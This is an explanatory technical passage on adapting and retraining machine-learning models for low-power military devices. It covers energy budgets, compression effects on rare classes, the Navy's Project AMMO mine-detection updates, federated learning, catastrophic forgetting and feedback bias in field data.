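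Even with those numbers corrected, the reward would omit ammunition, civilians and whether the squad can hold the village afterwards. A commander considers these things without writing them down, but a reinforcement-learning program accounts only for what affects its reward. Corbett proposes giving the program the leader's own plan as an example to improve on. This might carry over some of the unwritten priorities, but he has not yet tested it.

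### When both sides learn

Most learning methods assume that the world stays the same while they learn about it. If the opponent is also learning, each side's adjustments make the other side's data out of date. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors has settled on paper against an opponent who favours rock. The opponent switches to scissors, so the first player switches to rock. The opponent then switches to paper, the first player to scissors, the opponent to rock and the first player to paper. After six changes, both are back where they began, even though each change was a correct response to the other player's last move.

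In some simple games, the cycle does little harm in the long run. If each player in a two-player zero-sum game responds to the other's average behaviour over the match so far, those averages approach an equilibrium, even while the moves keep changing. But a good long-run average is little help to a unit in the field if its radio fails during an hour when the unit needs it.

A model that learns slowly keeps using a response after the opponent has learned to counter it. One that learns quickly may react to chance events, and it gives the opponent more opportunities to steer it. Two fast-learning automated systems could also trigger changes in each other that no commander ordered, which risks escalation. A risk budget like Li and Huang's limits the expected loss even against an opponent who adapts, but it doesn't make the two sides' behavior stable.

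Convergence to an equilibrium is difficult even in small games. In preliminary experiments with a version of the food-collecting game in which nothing was hidden, Petran and Edelkamp tried a form of self-play designed to approach an equilibrium, but it did not converge.

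## Running and training models on a few watts

A model at the tactical edge runs on the same battery as the rest of the device. Suppose an unattended sensor, a box that watches a track and reports passing vehicles, has a 100 watt-hour battery. A 15-watt computer would empty it in 6.7 hours and a 2-watt computer in 50 hours, even if the camera and radio used no power.

DARPA's *Semantically-Aware ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), a call for proposals from August 2026, is for software that analyzes a small drone's video and transmits only the parts relevant to the operator's question. The added computing may draw at most 5 watts, and the objective is 2 watts, not counting the camera and radio. The software must also cut the transmitted video by at least 90% while keeping 85% of its value for the task. DARPA considers large vision-language models, which interpret images and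 text together, too power-hungry for this. Bidding closed on 23 September, so there are no results yet.

### Where the energy goes

A chip uses energy to do arithmetic and to move numbers to and from memory. To compute each output of a fully connected layer, the chip multiplies every input by a separate weight and adds up the results. With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, it must fetch 100,000 weights and do 100,000 multiplications. If every number has 8 bits, the weights make up 99% of the data the chip moves.

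*Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers* (Schubert, Kasper and colleagues, 2026) uses such counts to predict how much energy a network will need. It cites earlier research which found that moving data uses the most energy, especially in systems with several levels of memory. Two models that do the same amount of arithmetic can therefore need different amounts of energy.

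On the simplest chips, a model's running time is a good guide to its energy use. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) cites measurements of 400 small image classifiers on microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers found in household appliances. Power varied by less than 1% from model to model, so a model that took twice as long used about twice the energy.

A device can also save energy by sleeping. If a 15-watt computer works for one second in ten and draws 0.5 watts the rest of the time, its average power is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.95 watts. But a vehicle may pass during the nine seconds of sleep, so a microphone or another low-power sensor has to stay on and wake the computer.

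Sending data by radio can use more energy than running a model, as it did in benchmarks cited in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (Ellis, 2026). Suppose the sensor takes 100-kilobyte pictures and has a 5-watt radio that sends 100 kilobits a second. Sending each picture takes 8 seconds and uses 40 joules. If the 15-watt computer needs a tenth of a second to check a picture, each check uses 1.5 joules. Checking ten pictures and sending one therefore uses 55 joules, compared with 400 joules for sending all ten.

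### Making models smaller and faster

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.008 apart, and 4 bits allow 16 values about 0.13 apart. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory needed and the data the chip has to move by three-quarters. Engineers can round the weights after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adjusts to it. The second method can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

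Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output. If it leaves zeros scattered among the other weights, an ordinary chip may save no time, because multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Removing whole groups of weights makes the model run faster on almost any chip, but it also removes some useful weights.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher rates a picture as 70% truck, 25% bus and 5% tank, the student also learns that the vehicle looks more like a bus than a tank, which the label "truck" alone would not show. Using a small student reduces size and delay, and distillation recovers some of the accuracy lost by making the model smaller. *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026) points out that distillation does not itself reduce size or delay.

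Early exit lets a model stop partway through when an intermediate answer has a high enough confidence score. If the first exit needs 20% of the full computation and 80% of inputs leave there, the average computation is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36% of the full amount. Accuracy falls when wrong answers score high enough to exit early. Smoke, clutter or a clever opponent can reduce the saving by making more inputs ambiguous, so the battery drains fastest when the sensor has the most to process.

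### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a mine detector examines 1,000 objects and finds 18 of the 20 mines among them. After compression, it finds 13 and makes no other new errors. Its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but the share of mines it finds falls from 90% to 65%.

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, measured a milder version of this effect in a model that recognises 120 plant conditions. They replaced a large model with a smaller one and then stored the smaller one with 8-bit weights. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 98.51% to 98.46%. They also calculated the F1 score for each class, which combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The loss fell almost entirely on classes with few training images:

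| Training images in the class | Number of classes | Average F1, large model | Average F1, small 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 17 | 91.17% | 88.60% |
| 100–199 | 12 | 92.84% | 90.05% |
| 200–499 | 38 | 97.91% | 97.85% |
| 500–999 | 30 | 99.07% | 98.98% |
| 1,000 or more | 23 | 98.60% | 98.81% |

F1 averaged over all classes fell by 0.64 points, of which 0.60 came from the smaller model and 0.04 from the 8-bit step. Some rare classes have so few test images that one or two mistakes change their scores sharply, and Ahmed and Abbas trained each model only once.

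Pruning has a similar effect. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested it on chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. In the X-ray set, the most common label has 44,625 training images and the rarest has 88. They removed up to 95% of the weights, using four methods. With every method, accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rare conditions than for common ones. Khalid and colleagues suspect that a network develops many overlapping ways to recognise common classes but only a few to recognise rare ones, so pruning is more likely to remove something essential to a rare class.

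Khalid and colleagues also compared pruning methods. Removing the smallest weights worked well up to a point, after which accuracy collapsed. Accuracy declined more gradually in networks that kept the weights with the most influence on the training error. But the researchers trained these networks after pruning and did not retrain the ones that lost their smallest weights, so the difference may not be due to the choice of weights alone.

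Quantisation can also favour common classes. *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (2026) explains that standard methods choose rounding steps using statistics pooled across all the data, which the common classes dominate. Differences that matter only for a rare class may then be rounded away, particularly at 4 or 2 bits. If a unit compresses a model using its own recordings, these are likely to be few and unbalanced. *Compressing Model with Few Class-Imbalance Samples* (2025) found that existing methods for compressing with few examples lose significantly more accuracy when the examples are unbalanced.

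The errors may change even when their number stays about the same. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of language models in which quantisation switched 5–13.6% of answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. The plant model changed its answer on 240 of 16,363 test images but made only eight more errors in total. An operator who has learned where the old model fails would have to learn where the new one does.

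### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Many safeguards depend on the model's confidence. Early exit stops the computation based on it, and an operator may use it to decide which alarms to check. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, predictions with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time.

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues tested 16 quantisation methods on ten models that match images with text. At 8 bits, calibration improved in nearly 40% of their tests. Results depended heavily on the method. Quantising the text part of the model as well as the image part, without further training, almost doubled the calibration error. Methods that included training reduced the error by 5% overall.

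On unfamiliar inputs, quantised models handled artificial noise and blur better, gaining 8.9% in relative accuracy on average, but handled natural changes, such as sketches of familiar objects, slightly worse. Their ability to recognise that an input belonged to no known class rose and fell with their ordinary accuracy. Bouguerra and colleagues attribute this pattern to rounding, which removes some of the fine detail that noise would disturb, but also some that distinguishes an object from its surroundings.

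A model that loses this detail may rely more on the background. Bouguerra and colleagues measured how much worse the models did on pictures with misleading backgrounds than on ordinary ones. With the simplest method, this gap grew by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points when they reduced the weights to 4 bits. With their best method, the 4-bit increase was 4.0 points. A vehicle detector with the same weakness might recognise a truck on a road and miss it in an orchard. Bouguerra and colleagues simulated the quantisation, so their results do not include errors that a particular chip might add.

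Some systems report a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) notes that such a system can meet its overall target while failing on a rare group. If the set contains the right answer for 92% of 950 common objects and 52% of 50 rare ones, it does so for 900 of the 1,000 objects, which meets the 90% target. Testers can detect this failure only by scoring the rare group separately, using the compressed model that will go into the field.

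### Why learning costs more than inference

During inference, an input passes forward through the model's layers once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates a gradient for every weight, or the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. In a fully connected layer, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because the chip computes gradients for both the weights and the layer's inputs. The training program then adjusts the weights and repeats the process for many examples.

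Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights, keeps two running averages for each one. Leaving out two small corrections, it updates them as follows:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m*/√*v*

Here *g* is the gradient, η sets the step size, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. *Phase-HDC* (2026) compares *m*, which keeps the weight moving in a consistent direction, to the velocity of a rolling ball. Dividing by √*v* makes the steps smaller where gradients are large or erratic.

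Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A model with 10 million weights needs about 10 MB for its weights during 8-bit inference. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) explains that ordinary training with Adam stores the weights, the gradients and Adam's two running averages, and that the gradients and each average take as much memory as the weights. For this model at 32 bits, that is four times 40 MB, or 160 MB. The device must also store the activations from the forward pass because the backward pass uses them again.

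Storing everything with 8 bits would save memory, but rounding can erase small updates. If a weight can move only in steps of 0.008, for example, an update of 0.001 leaves it unchanged. Training programs therefore often keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up. *Phase-HDC* proposes a method that keeps no history of past gradients, so it needs no more memory between training steps than the finished model does. It still needs extra working memory during each step.

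### Training on a small device

The simplest way to save memory during training is to update only part of the model. To compute a weight's gradient, the chip has to store the input that the weight multiplied. It doesn't need that input to compute the gradient of a bias, the constant that a layer adds to its output, so updating only biases saves much of the memory used for activations. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) reports about 64% accuracy with about 134 kB of memory from updating only the biases in the later layers, and about 60% accuracy from updating only the last layer. A more selective method is to find the few layers where updating the weights improves accuracy most within the memory limit.

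These methods suit small changes, such as a new camera angle. If the early layers discard the details that reveal a vehicle under new camouflage, retraining the last layer cannot recover them.

The device can also discard activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them, a technique that *MONET* (2026) describes. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic, and so usually more energy.

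Very small models can learn on cheap hardware. Ellis trained an entire network with Adam on a microcontroller board that costs $15–40, using about 30 images each of a blank page, a cup and a pen. The network learned to tell them apart in about nine minutes. It had 20,595 weights, about 1/500 of the 10 million in the earlier example. A person had also labelled the training images, which nobody does for a sensor in a field.

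A solar-powered sensor may run out of energy halfway through training. Schubert and colleagues' method saves the state of the computation between layers, in memory that keeps its contents without power, and resumes when the energy store has recharged. No layer can therefore use more energy than one charge provides. If the store holds 10 millijoules, a network with five layers of 4 millijoules each can finish, although it needs 20 millijoules in total. A network that needs only 14 millijoules in total cannot finish if one of its layers needs 12.

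The method searches for suitable networks using predictions of their energy use, without measuring each one on the chip. The average error of these predictions, weighted by energy, was 16.6%. For forward passes alone it was 46.9%, so a layer predicted to just fit the energy budget may exceed it. Designers would need to leave a margin or measure the network they choose.

### Neuromorphic chips and event-driven computing

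A conventional chip usually processes every camera frame in full, even if nothing has moved. The units in a neuromorphic chip work more like nerve cells, adding up incoming pulses and sending a pulse of their own only when the total passes a threshold. Each pixel in an event camera likewise sends a signal only when the brightness changes. Many neuromorphic designs also place memory next to the processing units, so data travels a shorter distance.

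How much energy an event-driven system saves depends on how much of the scene changes. Suppose a camera has 100,000 pixels and 2% of them change between frames. An event-driven system handles 2,000 events, while a conventional one processes 100,000 values. If each event takes ten times as much energy as a value processed in an orderly batch, the event-driven system uses a fifth as much energy as the conventional one. But if wind moves leaves in the scene and 20% of the pixels change, it uses twice as much.

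Sofia and colleagues call neuromorphic computing the most promising path to learning on low-power military devices. They cite DARPA's SyNAPSE programme, which identified brain-inspired computing as a way to build systems that learn from experience using little energy, though this is a goal rather than a measured energy saving.

A conventional computer that sleeps until a microphone wakes it already avoids most of the work in a quiet scene, so neuromorphic hardware may save little more power there. Spiking networks are also awkward to train because each unit either sends a pulse or does not, so there is no smooth slope from which to calculate a gradient. A convincing test would compare whole neuromorphic and conventional devices, including sensors and memory, at the same accuracy and in both quiet and busy scenes. DARPA's ISR topic allows neuromorphic hardware but does not favour it over quantised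 networks or other low-power designs.

### DARPA's research on energy and low-resource computing

DARPA's Mapping Machine Learning to Physics programme, or ML2P, aims to predict a model's power use and performance before anyone builds it. Designers could then choose how much accuracy to give up for longer battery life. Military Aerospace's *Military researchers to brief industry on designs for energy-efficient machine learning* (2025) reported the plans shortly before DARPA briefed companies that August. Schubert and colleagues' energy predictor does something similar for one microcontroller, and its errors show why the task is hard even on a simple chip.

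In June 2026, DARPA asked for ideas about much smaller systems. Defence Blog's *Pentagon wants computers that work with almost no power or memory* (2026) says the request covers computers that run on nanowatts, use kilobytes or even bytes of memory, and keep working when their hardware is unreliable. DARPA does not want modest improvements to existing processors. A 2-watt computer uses a billion times as much power as a 2-nanowatt one, and 8 kilobytes would hold only about 8,000 8-bit weights. Computers this small could run simple detectors that wake a larger system, but not the models that DARPA wants for drone video.

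The request also covers computing with data from untrustworthy sources and systems that can reprogram themselves without outside tools. A device that did both might adapt far from its engineers, but would have little power left to check its own changes. DARPA is surveying ideas and has not committed to building anything.

### Removing radio interference at the tactical edge

Jain, Trepagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Applied AI-Enhanced RF Interference Rejection*, tested whether a model could clean up a radio signal quickly enough for conversation. The researchers, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, broadcast 15 hours of an audiobook through a walkie-talkie and recorded the signal. They mixed the recording with synthetic 5G signals at different strengths and trained several models to recover the speech. They compared the models with a matched filter, the standard method, which uses only the structure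 of the wanted signal. The models could also learn the structure of the interfering signal.

The system collects 10,240 samples at 50,000 samples a second, which takes 205 milliseconds, and then runs the model. To avoid falling behind, the model has to finish before the next batch is ready. They timed three models on a server processor and on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for use in the field:

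| Model | Weights | Time on server processor | Time on Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 4.0 million | 28 ms | 467 ms |
| Full transformer | 217.6 million | 439 ms | 2,905 ms |
| Transformer decoder | 38.9 million | 4 ms | 25 ms |

Only the decoder was fast enough on the Jetson. WaveNet took almost 19 times as long even though it has about a tenth as many weights, probably because it applies its weights again at every time step.

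With the decoder, the total delay in the laboratory was about 240 milliseconds, mostly from collecting samples. Speech remained intelligible at a signal-to-interference ratio about 7 decibels lower than with the matched filter, so the interference could be about five times as powerful.

The decoder's weights stay fixed while it runs. Jain and colleagues tested it on one minute of speech and on interference of the same general type as in training. They report early success with 5G signals recorded over the air but plan to test new kinds of interference later, so the study does not show how well the model would work against an opponent who changes the signal. The study also reports the model's delay but not its power use. The model runs only about an eighth of the time, but battery life depends on how much power the Jetson draws both while working and while waiting.

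### Power for safety

The equipment that keeps an adaptive model within limits runs on the same battery as the model. Adding a 0.5-watt monitor to a 2-watt model cuts the sensor's running time from 50 hours to 40. If the sensor logs one 100-kilobyte picture a second so that engineers can investigate a failure, it stores 18 gigabytes in 50 hours. Keeping an older set of weights as a backup takes storage but little energy, whereas running a backup model continuously so that it can take over at once could double the energy used for inference.

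Designers may compress the monitor too, but it may then lose accuracy on rare inputs, where the main model most needs supervision. Sofia and colleagues recommend that a system continuously check its own computing capacity, energy and confidence, but these checks add to the load. For example, DARPA's ISR topic requires the software to attach a confidence value and a reason to what it sends while staying within its power limit.

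If a device saves power by switching off its monitor first, it will run without supervision at the end of a mission, perhaps when its link has also failed. Reserving energy for the monitor from the start avoids this but leaves less for the model.

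## Retraining models in the field

Field retraining changes a model's weights between missions or near the front, using data from operations. A computer on a ship or at a base can do the training, so the battery-powered device only has to run the finished model. The best-documented military example is the search for sea mines with unmanned underwater vehicles.

Navy divers usually program a route into a torpedo-shaped vehicle and carry it to the search area in a small boat, according to Lidovky.cz's *Pro obnovení lodní dopravy v Hormuzu*, a Czech report that draws on the New York Times. The vehicle stays at a constant height above the seabed and scans it with sonar. After the crew recover it, a computer joins the echoes into one picture. Scott Savitz, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, says in the report that searchers have to tell mines from rocks, debris in shipping lanes and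 things people threw overboard centuries ago. Marine life adds more clutter in coastal waters, according to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*.

A recognition model searches the picture for objects that look like mines. If it was trained on images of sandy seabed, it may do badly over rock. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii.

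### Project AMMO

DIU and the US Navy started Project AMMO in 2022 to update these models faster. According to ExecutiveBiz, Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory develop the models, and five software companies supplied tools to track, change and redeploy them. Of the five, Domino Data Lab connected the others' tools, and Latent AI adapted the models to the vehicles' hardware. Latent AI claims that this made inference four times as fast and cut power use by 20%. A briefing by Navy Captain Cameron Chen shows the workflow running from a cloud system through a forward base to the MK 18, the Navy's small underwater vehicle.

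The old process was slow largely because software updates had to wait for the vehicles' scheduled maintenance, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026). Bloomberg reports that the Navy can now send a new model to a vehicle when it surfaces, without lifting it out of the water.

The project has grown quickly. Its first contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a second award and an expansion beyond mines. In April 2026, the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026).

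### One update from start to finish

The public accounts of AMMO give total times but don't break them down by step. To illustrate where the time might go, suppose a team has to prepare its model for a seabed it has never searched.

The crew begin by collecting data. A vehicle that moves at 1.5 metres a second and scans a strip 100 metres wide covers 5.4 square kilometres in ten hours. It may cross only one type of seabed, or a current may tilt it and distort the picture. The crew also need to record the sonar settings, because otherwise engineers could mistake a change in the equipment for a change in the seabed.

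If the mission produces 10,000 images, too many for people to study one by one, software can rank them for review in minutes. Andreas Hellander is chief executive of Scaleout, a Swedish company whose software trains models across separate sites. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, he says the ranking software looks for uncertain detections, unfamiliar objects and changed conditions. However, a mine that the model classifies as a rock with high confidence may rank near the bottom of the list.

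Specialists then label the chosen images. At 30 seconds each, 500 images take about four hours, while all 10,000 would take 83 hours. Two specialists may disagree about a blurred shape, and sometimes a diver or a vehicle with a camera has to take a closer look. If that takes an hour for each of 20 doubtful objects, it adds 20 hours. Hellander says his company's software reduces the searching, but a person still has to label the material.

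Engineers then retrain the model, usually starting from its current weights. This may take minutes, as it did for Ellis's tiny network, or hours, depending on the model and the computer. The new version may learn a quirk of this one site, such as the texture of its sand, or become worse at a task it used to do well.

To check a retrained model, engineers run it on a fixed set of test images. They can also run it in shadow mode, in which it processes the same live data as the current model but operators don't act on its output. If the two versions disagree on 100 of 10,000 images, specialists can study those 100 in under an hour. Comparing them won't reveal a mine that both miss. How much testing an update needs depends on what has changed and how serious an error would be.

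Someone with authority must then approve the update, and in Hellander's account this is an operator. Signing takes a minute, but the approver may have seen only an average score that hides a failure on one type of mine. An update that changes the surrounding software may also need new security approval, which can take much longer. Hellander says integration and accreditation can be as demanding as the machine learning.

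Sending a retrained model to a vehicle is quick if the vehicle is at the surface. A model with 5 million 32-bit weights fills 20 megabytes, which a radio link of 10 megabits a second transfers in 16 seconds. Radio hardly works under water, and an acoustic link of 10 kilobits a second would need more than four hours. The transfer may break off, or the vehicle may receive a version meant for different hardware, so it should verify the whole file before it switches models, and keep the old one.

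If the update is faulty, the operator can restore the old weights in seconds or minutes. But this doesn't correct the maps that the faulty version helped to make. The team has to find out which areas that version searched, then either run the old model on the recordings or search those areas again. Without a log that links each result to a model version, they may have to repeat everything since the update.

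In this example, 34 hours pass before training starts, so a computer ten times as fast would hardly shorten the cycle. Reducing the number of doubtful objects, or inspecting them faster, would shorten it much more.

### How long updates really take

DIU reported that the AMMO tools cut update time by 97% at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* and Verdict (2024) both describe a drop from six months to a few days. The exercise covered most of the retraining cycle. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager, said in DIU's announcement that the participants collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators.

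Other figures for the same project differ. Domino Data Lab (2024) gave longer times on the very day of DIU's announcement, and its later material gives shorter ones:

| Source | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, in Defense Daily | Time to update a model | 6 months | A few days |
| Major Nick Ksiazek of DIU, in Bloomberg | Time to deploy a model | 6 months | Under a week |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Time to deploy a model | 6 months | 2 weeks |
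| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Time to retrain a model | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Time to deploy a model | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Time to retrain a model | 12 months | 6 days |

Latent AI claims an 18-fold reduction, which would turn six months into about ten days. The figures may differ because they come from different points in the project or were measured from different steps. It is also unclear whether Domino's two six-day periods overlap. If they don't, a complete update takes 12 days. In all the accounts, including on-the-record statements by DIU's officials, an update that once took at least half a year now takes days or a couple of weeks.

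Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". This prediction assumes that the Navy has enough recordings of Iranian mines or something similar. In September, *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) described a clearance mission there, but it is not publicly clear whether retrained models found any mines.

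A fast update is useful only if the new model is at least as good as the old one. Campbell told Bloomberg that the technology had halved seabed search time, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. The AMMO announcements from DIU and Domino don't give the share of mines the models find or the number of false alarms they raise. Independent evidence on mine hunting in general is also limited. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had too little performance data to determine how effective a different system, the mine-hunting equipment for the Navy's littoral combat ships, would be in operation.

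Some companies advertise much faster adaptation. Lockheed Martin used "minutes, not months" to describe BLADE's response to a radio link, and Smack uses "minutes" to describe planning. The US Air Force's three-hour updates contain threat information that people prepare. None of these is an example of engineers retraining, checking and approving a model within minutes.

The war in Ukraine supports a slower estimate, since the software changes that Sofia and colleagues describe there happened over months.

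### Federated learning

AMMO develops its models in a shared cloud system, so the data has to travel there. Sonar and video files are often too large or too secret to send. Federated learning leaves the data where it is. Each site trains its own copy of a shared model and sends only the changed weights to a coordinating computer. In the simplest method, the coordinator takes a weighted average:

*w* = (*n*₁/*n*)*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*w*₂ + …

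Here *w*₁ is the weights from the first site, *n*₁ is the number of examples it trained on, and *n* is the total number of examples. The coordinator sends *w* back to all the sites, and the process repeats. If a site has 10 gigabytes of recordings and the model fills 20 megabytes, sending the model once instead of the recordings reduces traffic by a factor of 500. Over 25 rounds, the factor falls to 20, or to 10 if the site also downloads the shared model each round.

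Averaging works best when the sites have similar data. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, the echo strength above which it raises an alarm. The best value is 0.4 on a sandy seabed and 0.8 on a rocky one, where harmless objects also return strong echoes. If the sandy site has 900 examples and the rocky one has 100, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. Performance barely changes at the sandy site, but the rocky site gets many false alarms. One remedy is to let each site adjust the shared model to its own seabed after each round, although this leaves several versions to test.

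Each site also still needs someone to label its data. The coordinator can't inspect the examples behind an update, so it has to evaluate the update by its effects. This makes mistakes harder to trace and lets an opponent who captures a site influence the shared model. The updates may also reveal something about the data that produced them. Hellander says the updates need to be "secured, validated and audited".

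### When units lose contact

According to Hellander, a device in Scaleout's system that loses its link keeps running the last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. If a coordinating computer fails, the sites can switch to another, and training continues with the sites that are still reachable. Small devices normally don't retrain themselves during a mission, because uncontrolled retraining "creates serious assurance problems".

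This is the company's description of its own product. Scaleout and BAE Systems Bofors have publicly demonstrated a recognition model running without a connection at −18°C. According to Hellander, the demonstration covered inference on the device, so it provides little evidence of how well the system merges updates after weeks of separation.

Suppose three boats start with version 7 of a model, and the third loses contact. The other two receive version 8, which has been retrained to recognise a new type of mine, while the third keeps version 7. All three then search neighbouring strips of seabed. An area that the third boat reports as clear may contain the new type of mine, and a confidence of 70% from version 7 may mean something different from 70% from version 8. The commander can allow for these differences only if every report includes the model's version number.

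Merging the versions is harder than replacing the old one. Suppose the third boat has also met the new mine and prepared an update at its own base. Recognising the mine requires raising one weight from 1.0 to 1.2, and version 8 already contains this change. If the coordinator adds the third boat's change of 0.2, the weight rises to 1.4, which may be as bad as 1.0. The coordinator could reduce the influence of old updates, but it might then lose something that only the third boat had learned. A safer method is to install version 8 on the third boat's computer and train it there on the boat's stored examples. This takes longer and works only if the boat has kept those examples.

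A unit that has been out of contact for a month may also receive several updates at once. Installing only the latest saves time, provided engineers have tested it on that unit's hardware. Hellander lists updating software safely across a mixed fleet among the main difficulties of fielding such systems. Commanders may prefer to let a unit keep a familiar old version until its mission ends, because changing versions midway would make earlier and later results hard to compare.

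### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new data can destroy an old skill, even if the model has room for both. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a very simple detector calculates a score from two features of an object, a bright echo and a long shadow:

score = *w*₁ × echo + *w*₂ × shadow

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score should be 1 for a mine and 0 for anything else. The only mine in the original training data has both features, and the detector has learned the weights *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, so it relies entirely on the echo. This works well until the vehicle moves to a site with bright rocks that cast no long shadow, where every rock scores 1 and sets off an alarm.

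Engineers now retrain the detector on the rocks alone. Training lowers *w*₁ to 0, which stops the false alarms. It leaves *w*₂ at 0, because the rocks have no long shadows and so provide no information about that weight. The mine now scores 0 as well. If the engineers test the new version only at the new site, they will find no errors.

Replay prevents this by mixing old examples with the new ones. If the training data contains both the mine and the rocks, the weights move to *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1. The detector then relies on the shadow and classifies both objects correctly. Replay often needs little storage. A thousand old images of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 megabytes. Choosing which images to store is harder, because replay doesn't protect the detector's ability to recognize a rare mine that is missing from the stored set. Secrecy rules may also prevent a unit from carrying old recordings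 into the field.

Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during retraining. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task. Training minimises:

new error + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ)²

In this formula, *u*ᵢ is the old value of a weight and *w*ᵢ is its new value. *F*ᵢ is the weight's importance, which engineers estimate from how strongly small changes in the weight affect the model's outputs on the old data. The symbol λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value, and the springs are stiffer for more important weights.

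In the mine example, both features are present in the old mine, so both weights have an importance of 1. With half the squared error on the rock as the new error, the methods give these results:

| Method | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Score of the mine | Score of a rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining on rocks alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
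| Penalty with λ = 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Replay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty fails here at every strength because it treats each weight separately. It cannot account for the fact that *w*₁ may safely fall if *w*₂ rises by the same amount. A fuller version that recorded the importance of every pair of weights would find the right answer, but for a model with 10 million weights it would need 100 trillion entries. The simple penalty does better when the new task can use weights that the old one hardly needed, since their importance is near zero and they can change freely.

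Experiments by van de Ven and Tolias in 2019 support this. They compared such methods on images of handwritten digits that a network learned in stages. Elastic weight consolidation failed when the network had to tell apart digits from different stages, and they concluded that this task seemed to require some form of replay. A mine detector faces a similar task when old and new mines lie on the same seabed. But digits are much simpler than sonar images, so the result is only a rough guide to how much a real detector would forget.

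The Navy could avoid some forgetting by keeping a separate set of weights for each region. Vehicles returning from the Strait of Hormuz to the Baltic would load their old Baltic model. At 20 megabytes each, 50 models need only a gigabyte of storage. Operators would have to know which model suits the area, and the method would fail if a mine from one region turned up in another.

### When a system shapes its own data

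Field data comes only from places where someone looked, and labels often exist only for objects that the model flagged. A model can therefore influence the data used to retrain it, a problem known as feedback bias.

Suppose an area contains 100 mines. The model finds 80 of them and raises 40 false alarms. Divers inspect all 120 alarms and label them correctly. Because nobody inspects anything else, the records include only the 80 mines the model found. The model's detection rate therefore appears to be 100%, when it is actually 80%.

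Retraining on these records can make the problem worse. If engineers treat every object without an alarm as harmless, the 20 missed mines become 20 training examples labelled harmless. The next version may then miss similar mines with greater confidence. The same thing happens if a busy team accepts the model's suggestions as labels without checking them. Software that monitors for falling confidence won't necessarily catch this, because the model's confidence may stay high even when it is wrong.

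Inspecting a random sample of the objects without alarms would give an unbiased estimate, but mines are rare. If 20 of 10,000 such objects are mines, a sample of 500 contains one mine on average, and more than a third of samples that size contain none. Engineers can improve the odds by choosing objects that a different sensor or a second, independently trained model flags. They can also place dummy mines at known positions. If the model finds 40 of 50 dummies, its detection rate for objects of that kind is probably near 80%, though a clean dummy may be easier to find than a mine after a year under silt and weed.

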